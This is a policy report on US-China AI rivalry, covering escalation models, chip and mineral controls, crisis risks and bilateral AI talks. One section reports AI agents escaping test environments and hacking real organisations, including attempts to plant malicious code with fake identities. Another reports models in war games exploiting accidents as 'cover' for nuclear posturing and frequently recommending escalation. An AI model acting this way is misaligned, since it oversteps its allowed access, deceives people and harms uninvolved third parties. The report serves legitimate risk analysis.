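It is also hard to tell early on whether a spiral will settle. If both countries start from zero, after one unit of time each has 9.5 at k = 0.9, where the spiral settles, and 10.5 at k = 1.1, where it does not. After ten units the figures are 63 and 172.

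### What the equations leave out

Richardson called the equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Governments sometimes do stop to think, and may hold back a restriction because a summit is near or impose one early to have something to trade away. With k positive, the equations also assume that pressure never makes a rival back down, whereas believers in deterrence expect that it will.

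Grievances do not stay constant either. A government imposes a chip ban as a response, but the ban can become a lasting grievance for the target country. Chinese officials may still want independence from American chips long after a particular ban is lifted. In the model's terms, part of the reaction has become grievance, and a later fall in k would not undo it.

The fit to data is weak. Richardson found that military spending by the two European alliances grew exponentially from 1908 to 1914 and took this as support. Smith points out that domestic pressures alone, or two countries arming against a third, could produce the same curve. Most reviews of later research find limited evidence for stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan appeared to fit them from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers. The peace researcher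 Dieter Senghaas thought the idea of action and reaction "highly dubious, if not completely false" and believed that domestic forces mostly drove arms policy.

The actions in the AI rivalry also have no common unit. Richardson could add up military budgets, but there is no way to add a chip ban to a mineral licence and a warning about software. The numbers above therefore illustrate a mechanism and are not measurements of the US-China rivalry.

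The straight-line form may also be wrong for AI. Smith reports an argument by the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator about military technologies in which each addition brings a larger gain than the last. They argue that a race in such technologies can settle at several levels, and that arms control might move it from a high level to a low one. AI could be such a technology if better models speed up work on their successors. Even a temporary agreement or quarrel might then have lasting effects.

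The model is still useful for asking whether a particular step was a response to the other side or would have happened anyway.

### Chips and minerals

The main steps since 2022 have gone both up and down:

| Date | Step | Direction | Most likely prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US restricts advanced chips for China | Up | China's long-term rise |
| April 2025 | China restricts some rare earths | Up | US tariffs |
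| April 2025 | US bans sales of Nvidia's H20 chip | Up | A product designed to meet earlier limits |
| October 2025 | China greatly widens its mineral controls | Up | A wider US blacklist |
| November 2025 | Both sides suspend measures for a year | Down | Each side's ability to hurt the other |
| January 2026 | US sets terms for licensed H200 sales | Down | Mostly American decisions |
| Summer 2026 | China warns about Claude; US official raises sanctions | Up | Security fears and Chinese progress |
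| September 2026 | US agencies accuse Chinese firms of distillation | Up | Conduct of Chinese companies |
| September to November 2026 | Both sides extend the truce to 10 January | Down | Trade negotiations |
| November 2026 | US restricts remote access to chips | Up | Evasion and a scandal at home |

The first chip controls were not a response to any particular move by Beijing. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical essay from mid-2025, traces them to the ideas in Washington that hardware is the best place to control AI and that the United States should use its hold on "choke point" technologies. Supporters would say the controls responded to China's military power, which had been growing for decades. Even so, the controls expressed a long-standing grievance more than they answered a specific Chinese action.

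Several later rules responded to what companies did. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with earlier American limits on sales to China, and Washington banned those sales in April 2025. Each control creates a market for products and services just outside it, and regulators then extend the control to cover them. This loop can keep tightening the controls even if the Chinese government does nothing new.

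The minerals dispute is a much clearer case of action and reaction. China first restricted rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, in April 2025, days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs. In late September the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Within two weeks China had greatly widened its rare-earth controls and added some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) also describes this expansion. The new controls reached well beyond AI, so they could hurt carmakers and other firms that had no part in the original dispute.

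The two governments then stepped back after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. China paused its new controls for a year, and Washington suspended the wider blacklist. In September 2026 Bessent announced a two-month extension of the truce, to 10 January 2027. Ma (2026) reports in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* that Beijing also kept some tariffs and port charges on hold, along with restrictions on 27 American companies and other bodies. Washington extended its own suspensions, including that of the blacklist.

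Both models can explain the truce. In the spiral model, two frightened governments saw where their responses were leading and stopped. In the deterrence model, China threatened real damage and the United States gave way, which may have taught Beijing that pressure works. Beijing gave way as well, so Washington could have drawn the same lesson.

The truce shows that the two governments can react less strongly to each other while their rivalry continues. It is poor evidence that AI talks can achieve this, because it resulted from trade bargaining almost a year before the official AI dialogue began. Its future also depends on issues outside AI, such as farm trade. According to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), Bessent said China was keeping its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling short on other farm goods.

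The American decision to license the H200 was also a de-escalation, since the United States had banned the weaker H20 less than a year earlier. Chinese companies ordered few of the chips and continued to develop their own. Self-reliance has probably become a settled aim for China, partly because of earlier controls, and a single concession did little to change it. If the push for self-reliance had been only a reaction to current controls, loosening them should have slowed it.

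### The dispute over models

By 2026 the two countries were also restricting each other's AI models. The Chinese model Kimi K3 came close enough to American models to shock many in Silicon Valley, and the argument in Washington over distillation grew sharper. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of double standards and AI hegemonism (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

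On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique. The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an American official who said Washington considered it the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

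American officials were responding here to the conduct of companies, and perhaps partly to an effect of their own policy. Distillation saves computing power, which the chip controls make scarce in China. But that saving would attract developers anywhere, and Chinese firms would probably have done some distillation without the controls.

China's warning about Anthropic's Claude is harder to interpret. Xiao reports that the China National Vulnerability Database found what it described as a backdoor, a hidden way into a system, and that Alibaba then banned Claude internally. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, wrote on 14 July that the authorities had told Chinese users to remove Anthropic's models, citing flaws that allowed American surveillance. The warning therefore could not have been a response to the September advisory. A real flaw would justify such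 a warning whatever the state of relations, but a government could also issue one to retaliate.

Xiao, writing five days before the advisory, saw a pattern of reciprocal actions that could become a "cycle of escalation" and undermine the AI dialogue. The pattern is real, but each government also had its own reasons to act. According to MacCarthy, the United States has used export controls to decide who may use its most capable models, partly because it feared that people in China would use them to attack American infrastructure. China, which had a similar fear of American attackers, was moving towards keeping its own most capable models closed. Both governments may have been reacting to models that had become more dangerous rather than to each other.

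MacCarthy suggests that Washington might also want to ban Chinese models to protect American AI companies, as its tariffs protect American carmakers from Chinese electric cars. Talks about security would do little to remove that commercial motive.

### The November rule and China's response

The US rule of 16 November 2026 restricts supplies of advanced chips to overseas data centres that serve companies from more than twenty countries under American arms embargoes, including China. It also requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get the licences, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The department issued the rule without the usual period for public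 comment.

Most of the evidence points to causes inside the United States. A bill to control remote access had already passed the House, and Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. ABC News reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed. Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres gave Washington a reason to act, but no new step by the Chinese government seems to have set the timing.

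The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, according to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), so it was also not the work of officials opposed to the AI talks. Because the Treasury leads those talks with China, it was well placed to explain the rule's purpose to Beijing in advance. Such an explanation would not remove the grievance, but it might soften the response, which is what containment requires.

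China's first response was milder than its response to the wider blacklist in 2025. On 17 November its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way" and called for consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xi met Trump two days later as planned. Beijing had responded to the blacklist within two weeks by imposing much broader controls of its own.

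This may mean that China's reactions have weakened, but two episodes are too few to be sure. The American steps differed between the two, and Beijing may have been waiting for the summit to pass. Beijing also has less need to announce a new measure, because it can let the pause on its mineral controls expire on 10 January. Trump and Xi are due to meet before then, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and AsiaOne reported that the fate of the truce would probably be left to that meeting.

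## How AI could worsen a US-China crisis

A US-China crisis could begin while the trade truce still holds, for example with a collision near Taiwan or a blackout that one country blames on the other. AI could make it worse. A malfunctioning system or an AI agent acting outside human control could look like an attack, faster machines could leave leaders less time to check reports, and the models that help officials compare options could be biased towards recommending force.

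The evidence for these three dangers is uneven. AI agents have already left test environments and reached other people's systems, but the evidence for the other two dangers comes mostly from simulations. Neither the US nor China has publicly blamed AI for a military crisis between them.

American and Chinese specialists have discussed such crises since October 2019 in a Track 2 dialogue, meaning talks between non-officials such as scholars and retired officials. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University run the dialogue. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

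Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, an essay from this dialogue, divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases. In the initiation phase, a system fails or a government uses it provocatively. The other country sees the resulting action and suffers its effects, which may include deaths or damage to infrastructure. It then responds, perhaps by retaliating. If the response also relies on AI, that AI could fail too.

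The usual way to rank risks is to multiply probability by seriousness, but Sisson points out that no accepted method exists for estimating how likely such a crisis is. Governments could instead count the scenarios they can foresee, or start with the systems closest to military use. In a reply to Sisson's essay, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua prefers to start with systems near deployment while watching for immature ones that might advance suddenly.

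### A malfunction taken for an attack

A runaway agent could cause a crisis like this:

1. An American company's agent gets out of a test and breaks into the network of a Chinese electricity company.
2. Chinese engineers find the intruder and trace it to computers in the United States.
3. Officials in Beijing have to decide whether anyone in Washington ordered the intrusion.
4. They conclude that someone did, and order a cyberattack in return.
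5. American officials, who may never have heard of the agent, see an unprovoked Chinese attack.

The same could happen with the countries swapped. So far only part of step 1 has happened: agents have escaped tests and entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic's models hacked three organisations during tests, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026), published a week after OpenAI disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic later counted four incidents, all in cybersecurity tests from the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the model to the internet. Anthropic then searched its records, had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

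Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar accident between 25 and 28 July. In 122 attempts at two cyber challenges, it found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to the incident report quoted by Willison (2026). The agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The institute said the attempts failed and that it knew of no real-world harm. OpenAI disclosed two more escapes on the day the institute published its findings, according to *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026).

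Anthropic's models ran without the safeguards that protect its released products, and neither model in the British tests was on sale in the form the institute used, so the incidents reveal little about how often customers' agents break out. But they show that a leading developer and a government laboratory can both lose control of an agent on the open internet, where it could reach a company in Shanghai as easily as one in London.

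The agents' behaviour also matters for step 3, because investigators who find fake identities and malicious code will suspect a criminal gang or an intelligence service. Dunton reported that the institute called the behaviour "novel and potentially deceptive". Such an accident can look deliberate because the agent is pursuing a goal, even though no official chose the target.

An AI model's country of origin is also poor evidence of who launched an attack with it. A criminal in a third country could run a Chinese open-weight model on a rented server, so an attack using such a model may have nothing to do with China.

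Xiao Qian of Tsinghua warns in the university's June 2026 collection that officials may increasingly see system failures as hostile intent, and that they could easily misread cyber incidents involving AI as deliberate escalation. No government is publicly known to have mistaken a runaway AI agent for a rival's attack.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a fictional crisis set in 2026. An American carrier group faced a crowd of Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait, and a new American AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The teams then planned a response, and their choices depended on whether the fictional China wanted to escalate or keep the status quo. This suggests that what the injured country does and communicates after an accident can change the outcome. But all the teams played the American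 side, so the experiment did not test whether Chinese officials would believe an American explanation.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In 86 percent of the games, the software replaced a player's move with a more violent one at least once, and only that player was told it was an accident. The models sometimes tried to take advantage of this. Claude reasoned that its accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing", and Gemini planned to exploit its new reputation for recklessness. A human government might also be tempted to keep quiet about an accident, since admitting a loss of control is embarrassing and a rival's fear can be useful.

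Common standards for testing dangerous agents could break the chain at step 1, for example by requiring laboratories to confirm that a test is isolated before it starts. The standards would do less about people who download a model and ignore the rules. A conversation between the two governments could break the chain at step 3, which is the purpose of the incident channel they agreed on in September. Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, proposes in a reply to Sisson that the two countries agree on categories of failure and procedures for explaining unintended effects. He also wants protocols to confirm that a crisis message is real, because AI can forge an official's voice. Sun would add technical checks to help officials tell a failure from an attack.

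A message can help only if the operators know that their AI agent is out of their control. The activity in the British tests spanned four days, and some crises would leave less time than that.

### Less time to check

Jake Sullivan was President Joe Biden's national security adviser. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) argues that military AI raises the risk of an inadvertent conflict, even when no machine malfunctions, because it shortens the time in which armed forces make decisions.

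AI could leave leaders less time to check a warning, even if it speeds up their own staff's analysis. Suppose a government has 30 minutes to respond to a warning and its staff need 20 to work out what is happening, which leaves 10 to check whether the warning is real. If AI cuts the staff work to 5 minutes, leaders have 25 minutes to check. But if the rival also uses AI to move its forces faster, and the government now has only 12 minutes to respond, leaders have 7, fewer than before either side had the technology. These figures are invented, but they show why each country may want to speed up even though both would be safer if neither did. If the time left is less than a person needs, the government may let the machine respond on its own.

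There is little direct evidence for this danger. The closest experimental result comes from Payne, who had AI models play 21 simulated crisis games, 9 with no explicit deadline and 12 with a deadline known to the players. The games scored escalation on a scale where 450 is the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. The median peak for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Against other models, it lost all 4 games without a deadline and won 6 of 8 with one, often by escalating unexpectedly after earlier restraint.

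Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. The deadline marked the models' last chance to win, and did not force them to think faster. The result therefore supports the idea that people gamble when an opportunity is about to end, as with secret software flaws that lose their value once the target repairs them. It is much weaker evidence that hurried officials make careless mistakes.

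Testing standards can make a warning system more accurate, but they do not give anyone more time to respond. Agreements about military behaviour might provide that time. Kahl suggests that the two armed forces notify each other before exercises with drone swarms and other autonomous systems, so that neither has to work out in minutes what the other is doing. Kahl also proposes that a person approve any use of weapons in routine encounters between ships or aircraft, and that both countries promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems, since a leader who loses contact with their nuclear forces may feel unable to wait.

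Separating nuclear from conventional systems sounds helpful but may be impractical. Many missiles, bombers and satellite links serve both kinds of mission, and Sun doubts that the two countries can separate them. Sun would put more effort into judging what a rival's system is doing once it becomes active. Xiao (2025), also in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, asks both governments to keep official channels open even in a crisis. This takes little effort, but governments often cut contact to express anger, when they most need to check a warning.

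### Advice that favours force

A language model can influence the use of weapons without having authority over them. An official may ask one to compare five responses to an incident. If the model presents the forceful ones more persuasively, the official may leave the gentler ones out of the summary for the leader. The leader would then choose from a narrower list without knowing that a model shaped it. Officials in the other capital may be using a different model in the same way.

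*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of how models behave in such situations. Models ran eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models from a calm start, after an invasion and after a cyberattack, with ten games for each combination of model and starting scenario. They scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation.

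No model showed a statistically significant fall in tension over the 14 days. From the calm start, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. Every model built up its armed forces. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never took nuclear action, but it made up about 0.1 to 0.2 percent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7 percent of those of a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

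Lamparth and colleagues compared three OpenAI models with human experts playing the same Taiwan Strait crisis. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the humans did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. The models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. However, when the researchers added the president's priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation. The models also imitated particular people poorly, as describing the players as strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices.

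These models are now several generations old. Payne's 2026 games used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of them. The opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes. No model ever made a concession, though the options ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear step that the games' accident rule turned into all-out war.

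In Payne's games, credibility helped contain the crisis when the players were restrained and made it worse when they were aggressive. Two copies of Claude, each highly credible to the other, escalated quickly, and their game ended in seven turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 with similar credibility played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon.

A much larger study found far less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 151 scenarios and varied them to produce 9,514 questions. They put each question to eight American and Chinese models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. About half the scenarios asked how far a nuclear-armed country should escalate in a crisis. In these scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers, but the share recommending either a nuclear threat or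 nuclear use ranged from 8 to 23 percent across models.

The highest and lowest rates both came from Chinese models, GLM and ERNIE, so a model's nationality did not predict its advice. The country it was advising mattered more. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that such a difference is not necessarily bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first, which suggests that a government's public commitments can become part of a model's reasoning.

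The models' advice was also inconsistent. When asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. For 24 percent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not see this variation.

Language can also matter. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nation in the last round of a war game. Only that nation had nuclear weapons, so a launch guaranteed victory without retaliation. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 30 attempts at each version.

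| Position of the nation | English prompt | Japanese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97% | 90% |
| Level with its rival | 93% | 17% |
| Winning already | 40% | 0% |

When Touchent kept the prompt in English but told the model to reason in Japanese, launches by the winning side fell to 37 percent, from 93 percent when the model was told to reason in English. The 93 percent is higher than the 40 percent in the table because the instruction to reason in English itself raised the rate. Five other models launched in most attempts whatever the language. The experiment did not include Chinese, so it does not show whether the same model would advise Washington and Beijing differently.

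### What the simulations can tell governments

Two of the three models tested in both Touchent's and Jensen's experiments, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, launched nuclear weapons in at least 83 percent of attempts at every version of Touchent's, but recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of answers in Jensen's. The set-ups explain much of the difference. Touchent's prompt described an academic game in which the leadership expected to win and retaliation was ruled out. Jensen asked the models for a policy recommendation and did not set a goal of winning. Neither figure measures a model's general willingness to use nuclear weapons.

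Payne's 95 percent is also a share of whole games, not of answers to single questions. The games averaged about 16 turns, with a decision by each side. If each of about 31 decisions carried an independent 1 percent chance of nuclear use, about 27 percent of games would include it. Low rates in single questions can therefore add up to a considerable risk over a long crisis, although repetition alone does not explain a rate of 95 percent.

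Better prompts and newer models might remove these problems, but governments cannot assume that newer models will be less prone to escalation. The choice of model clearly matters, as the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed in 2024, yet the 2026 experiments still found frequent nuclear threats and unstable answers. The results also do not show how today's best models behave, since none of these experiments included Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

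The results are even weaker evidence of how governments would behave, because real leaders have advisers, allies and legislatures, and would live with the consequences. Payne suggests that models may escalate readily because they lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis. The human record isn't a firm basis for comparison either, because it covers only about 80 years and luck may have played a part. Of these experiments, only Lamparth's tested human experts on the same crisis.

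Simulations are more useful for finding faults in a particular advisory system before anyone relies on it. Jensen and colleagues recommend asking each question several times, shuffling the options and changing the country that the model advises. Touchent's and Payne's results are good reasons to vary the language and the deadline too. Each government could adopt these tests as a standard for its own systems without trusting the other. Kahl proposes that the two countries exchange the principles and procedures they use to test military AI, but not the code. These measures would improve the advice each leader receives, but neither government could be sure that the other had tested the system it actually uses.

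### Whether a human in the decision is a safeguard

The United States and China have agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons and, since November 2026, that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. How much this helps depends on whether those people question the AI's output. They may defer to a machine even when it is wrong, which is called automation bias, or reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which is called algorithm aversion.

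Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested deference and aversion to AI advice among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after seeing advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to defer to it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore lead officials to rely too heavily on AI if it gave them confidence without teaching them how the systems fail.

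The participants were members of the public, and trained officers may do better. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the public with people at the US Military Academy and found the military group less prone to automation bias and better at judging what AI can do. This is encouraging, but the military group came from one American institution. The study also notes that senior commanders can make mistakes in adopting AI that a careful operator may not be able to correct.

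Horowitz and Kahn cite a real case of this danger from 2003. An American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after the battery's computer classified the plane as an incoming missile. People were in charge of the battery, but they had little time and acted on the computer's mistake.

Human control does not guarantee restraint, even when people think for themselves. In Lamparth's experiment, human teams that acted aggressively in the first move were 94 percent likely to do so again in the second. Teams that de-escalated in the first move were still 65 percent likely to act aggressively in the second. The three models were more likely than people to act aggressively after de-escalating, at 73 to 86 percent, but with only 48 human teams, the gap between people and GPT-4 could be due to chance.

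Sun warns that in many systems described as under human control, the person does little more than give formal approval. The Patriot crew, for example, had the authority to hold fire but lacked the time and independent information to know that they should. An agreement would be stronger if it specified how much time the person must have and what evidence they must see besides the machine's summary.

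## What the two governments have said and agreed, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, the United States and China have signed one declaration on AI alongside other countries, held two known rounds of official talks on AI and announced several understandings, which the two governments sometimes describe differently. These agreements are general, and the two countries have never publicly agreed on how much time or evidence a person must have before approving a military action that AI recommends.

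### What counts as an agreement

Dialogue means talks in which each side explains its views and hears the other's, whether or not they agree on anything. Talks can produce four levels of commitment. An exchange of views leaves both sides free to act as before, though they may promise to meet again. An understanding is a point that both sides say they accept, usually in readouts, the separate summaries that each government writes. A joint statement is one text that both approve, so neither can later dispute the wording, but breaking it has only political consequences. A binding agreement creates duties under international law. A document's title does not determine its level. A memorandum of understanding, for example, is binding if the governments meant it to be, though most are not.

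Separate readouts let each leader stress what is popular at home, but they make it hard to tell exactly what the two governments agreed. An understanding is firmest where both readouts use the same wording and weakest where only one government mentions it.

| Date | Event | Level | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since October 2019 | Track 2 talks | None, as no government takes part | Proposals and shared definitions |
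| November 2023 | Bletchley summit | Joint statement with other countries | A common warning about frontier models |
| May 2024 | Geneva talks | Exchange of views | No agreement announced |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Understanding in both readouts | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | Understanding | Plan to hold AI talks |
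| 20 September 2026 | New York talks | Exchange of views | Agreement to keep talking |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Washington summit | Understanding in both readouts | A regular dialogue and an incident channel |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Understanding that only the American side reports | Humans involved in military decisions |

None of these is a binding agreement, and the two countries have not issued a joint statement on AI by themselves.

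### From Track 2 to Lima

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue began four years before the two governments began discussing AI with each other. Its members cannot make commitments for either government, but they can try out definitions and proposals that officials are not ready to endorse. Non-officials have also agreed on more exact wording than governments have. In Beijing in March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists that included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao declared that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. They probably found it easier to be exact because none of them had to enforce the rule.

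At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the United States and China joined 26 other countries and the European Union in a declaration on AI safety, which warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration did not require any country to test a model or hold one back. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments that included the United States agreed with leading companies to test new models before release. China was not in that group, so the two countries had no common way of measuring the danger they had both described.

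Two weeks later, Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed to start government talks on AI. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese side, which included officials from the ministries that handle technology, industry and economic planning.

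American officials had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over their technology controls. The Chinese delegation protested against the controls anyway, and the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Washington called the talks "candid and constructive" and Beijing called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Diplomats often use "candid" for a meeting with open disagreement. Both governments expressed interest in continuing, but the Geneva group did not meet again.

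Biden and Xi reached their best-known understanding on AI in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House readout, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Beijing's readout included the same point. The leaders did not sign a common text, although people often call the understanding the Lima agreement.

The Lima understanding covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could still detect a supposed missile launch, judge how reliable the warning is and recommend a response, as long as a person gives the order. The Pentagon had already gone further in its 2022 nuclear review, where it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima wording leaves out the actions that inform the decision, where the biased advice and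 mistaken warnings described in the previous section would do their damage.

In Lima, China nevertheless changed its public position. Two months earlier, at a conference in Seoul on military AI, it had declined to join about 60 countries in endorsing a document that called for human control and involvement in nuclear weapons use. Beijing may have objected to other parts of that document or preferred to settle the matter with Washington directly.

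The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, treats the Lima promise as a product of the Geneva talks. If that is right, it is the best evidence so far that talks between the two governments can lead to a firmer commitment. The link is plausible, since the two governments took up the same subject within six months. But Biden's and Xi's senior advisers also met several times in 2024, and nobody outside the two governments can tell which conversations contributed to it. The promise was also easy to make, because neither country had said it wanted to let a machine launch nuclear weapons.

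Official AI talks then stopped for 28 months, between the Geneva and New York meetings. During that time, a new US administration took office and AI agents came into wide use. Xiao found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without another round.

### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists aircraft, beef, poultry, rare earths, Iran and North Korea, but does not mention AI. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

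Yet Bessent had ranked talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment. The White House may have left AI off its list only because the two sides had agreed on nothing beyond the intention to talk.

The two governments also had different aims for the talks. According to aisafetychina, Bessent wanted them to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminal groups. Meeting that aim would require more of China, because most leading Chinese models have open weights. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, spoke more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety and of checking the brakes before setting off.

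Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, anticipated this difficulty on 14 May. She supported exchanges on incident reports, methods for evaluating models and deepfake detection, but warned that China would not let itself be "folded passively" into rules that the United States had written alone. She also objected to using AI security as an all-purpose reason to restrict open-source models. An American negotiator who followed Bessent's description would have had to ask for some such restriction.

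Chinese experts differed about how exclusive the talks should be. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, argued that only China and the United States had the resources and influence to move the world towards an effective framework. Cai insisted that AI governance must include poorer countries and not become a closed club. Sun of Tsinghua proposed extending the Lima understanding to Britain, France and Russia, and adding practical rules for assessing and controlling the risks. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so he sees the task as deciding which uses are acceptable.

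Bessent expected talks to start within four to eight weeks. The first publicly reported round took place about eighteen weeks after the summit.

### What each side means by "strategic stability"

In Beijing the two presidents also agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". In nuclear strategy, "strategic stability" usually means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis or by building more weapons, so a reader in Washington could take the phrase as a promise to reduce risk.

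Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and found that Beijing meant much more by the term than Washington did. Liu wrote that "Washington wants economic calm; Beijing wants political caution." China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said stability included keeping competition within "proper limits", respecting China's "core interests" and accepting each country's path of development. He tied it to the three joint communiqués of 1972 to 1982 that are the basis of US-China relations, all of which deal with Taiwan. The American fact sheet did not mention Taiwan, which Xi called the most important issue between the two countries.

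The wording moved further in China's direction in September. The American fact sheet in May based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". After the Washington summit, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) gave the basis as "respect, fairness and reciprocity", and Xi spoke of adding new substance to the relationship. Wang had linked respect to China's core interests. The title of the American fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), mentions only fairness and reciprocity. The title is weak evidence of what Trump accepted in private, but it does indicate which words the White House wanted Americans to notice.

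For AI, the meaning of "stability" matters most for chip controls. The United States can tighten them and keep its word if stability means a lower risk of crisis and the two sides keep talking, but new controls are a breach if it means respect for China's development. This difference may partly explain why Guo could describe the November chip rule as contrary to what the two presidents had agreed while American officials saw no contradiction, and it can leave each government with a sincere grievance against the other.

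The two governments might not have agreed to more precise wording. Liu calls the ambiguity "mutually useful", and it allowed them to start meeting regularly despite their disagreements over Taiwan and technology. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for strategic stability, according to Xinhua. If they can agree on the plan's contents, it could specify what the phrase requires.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

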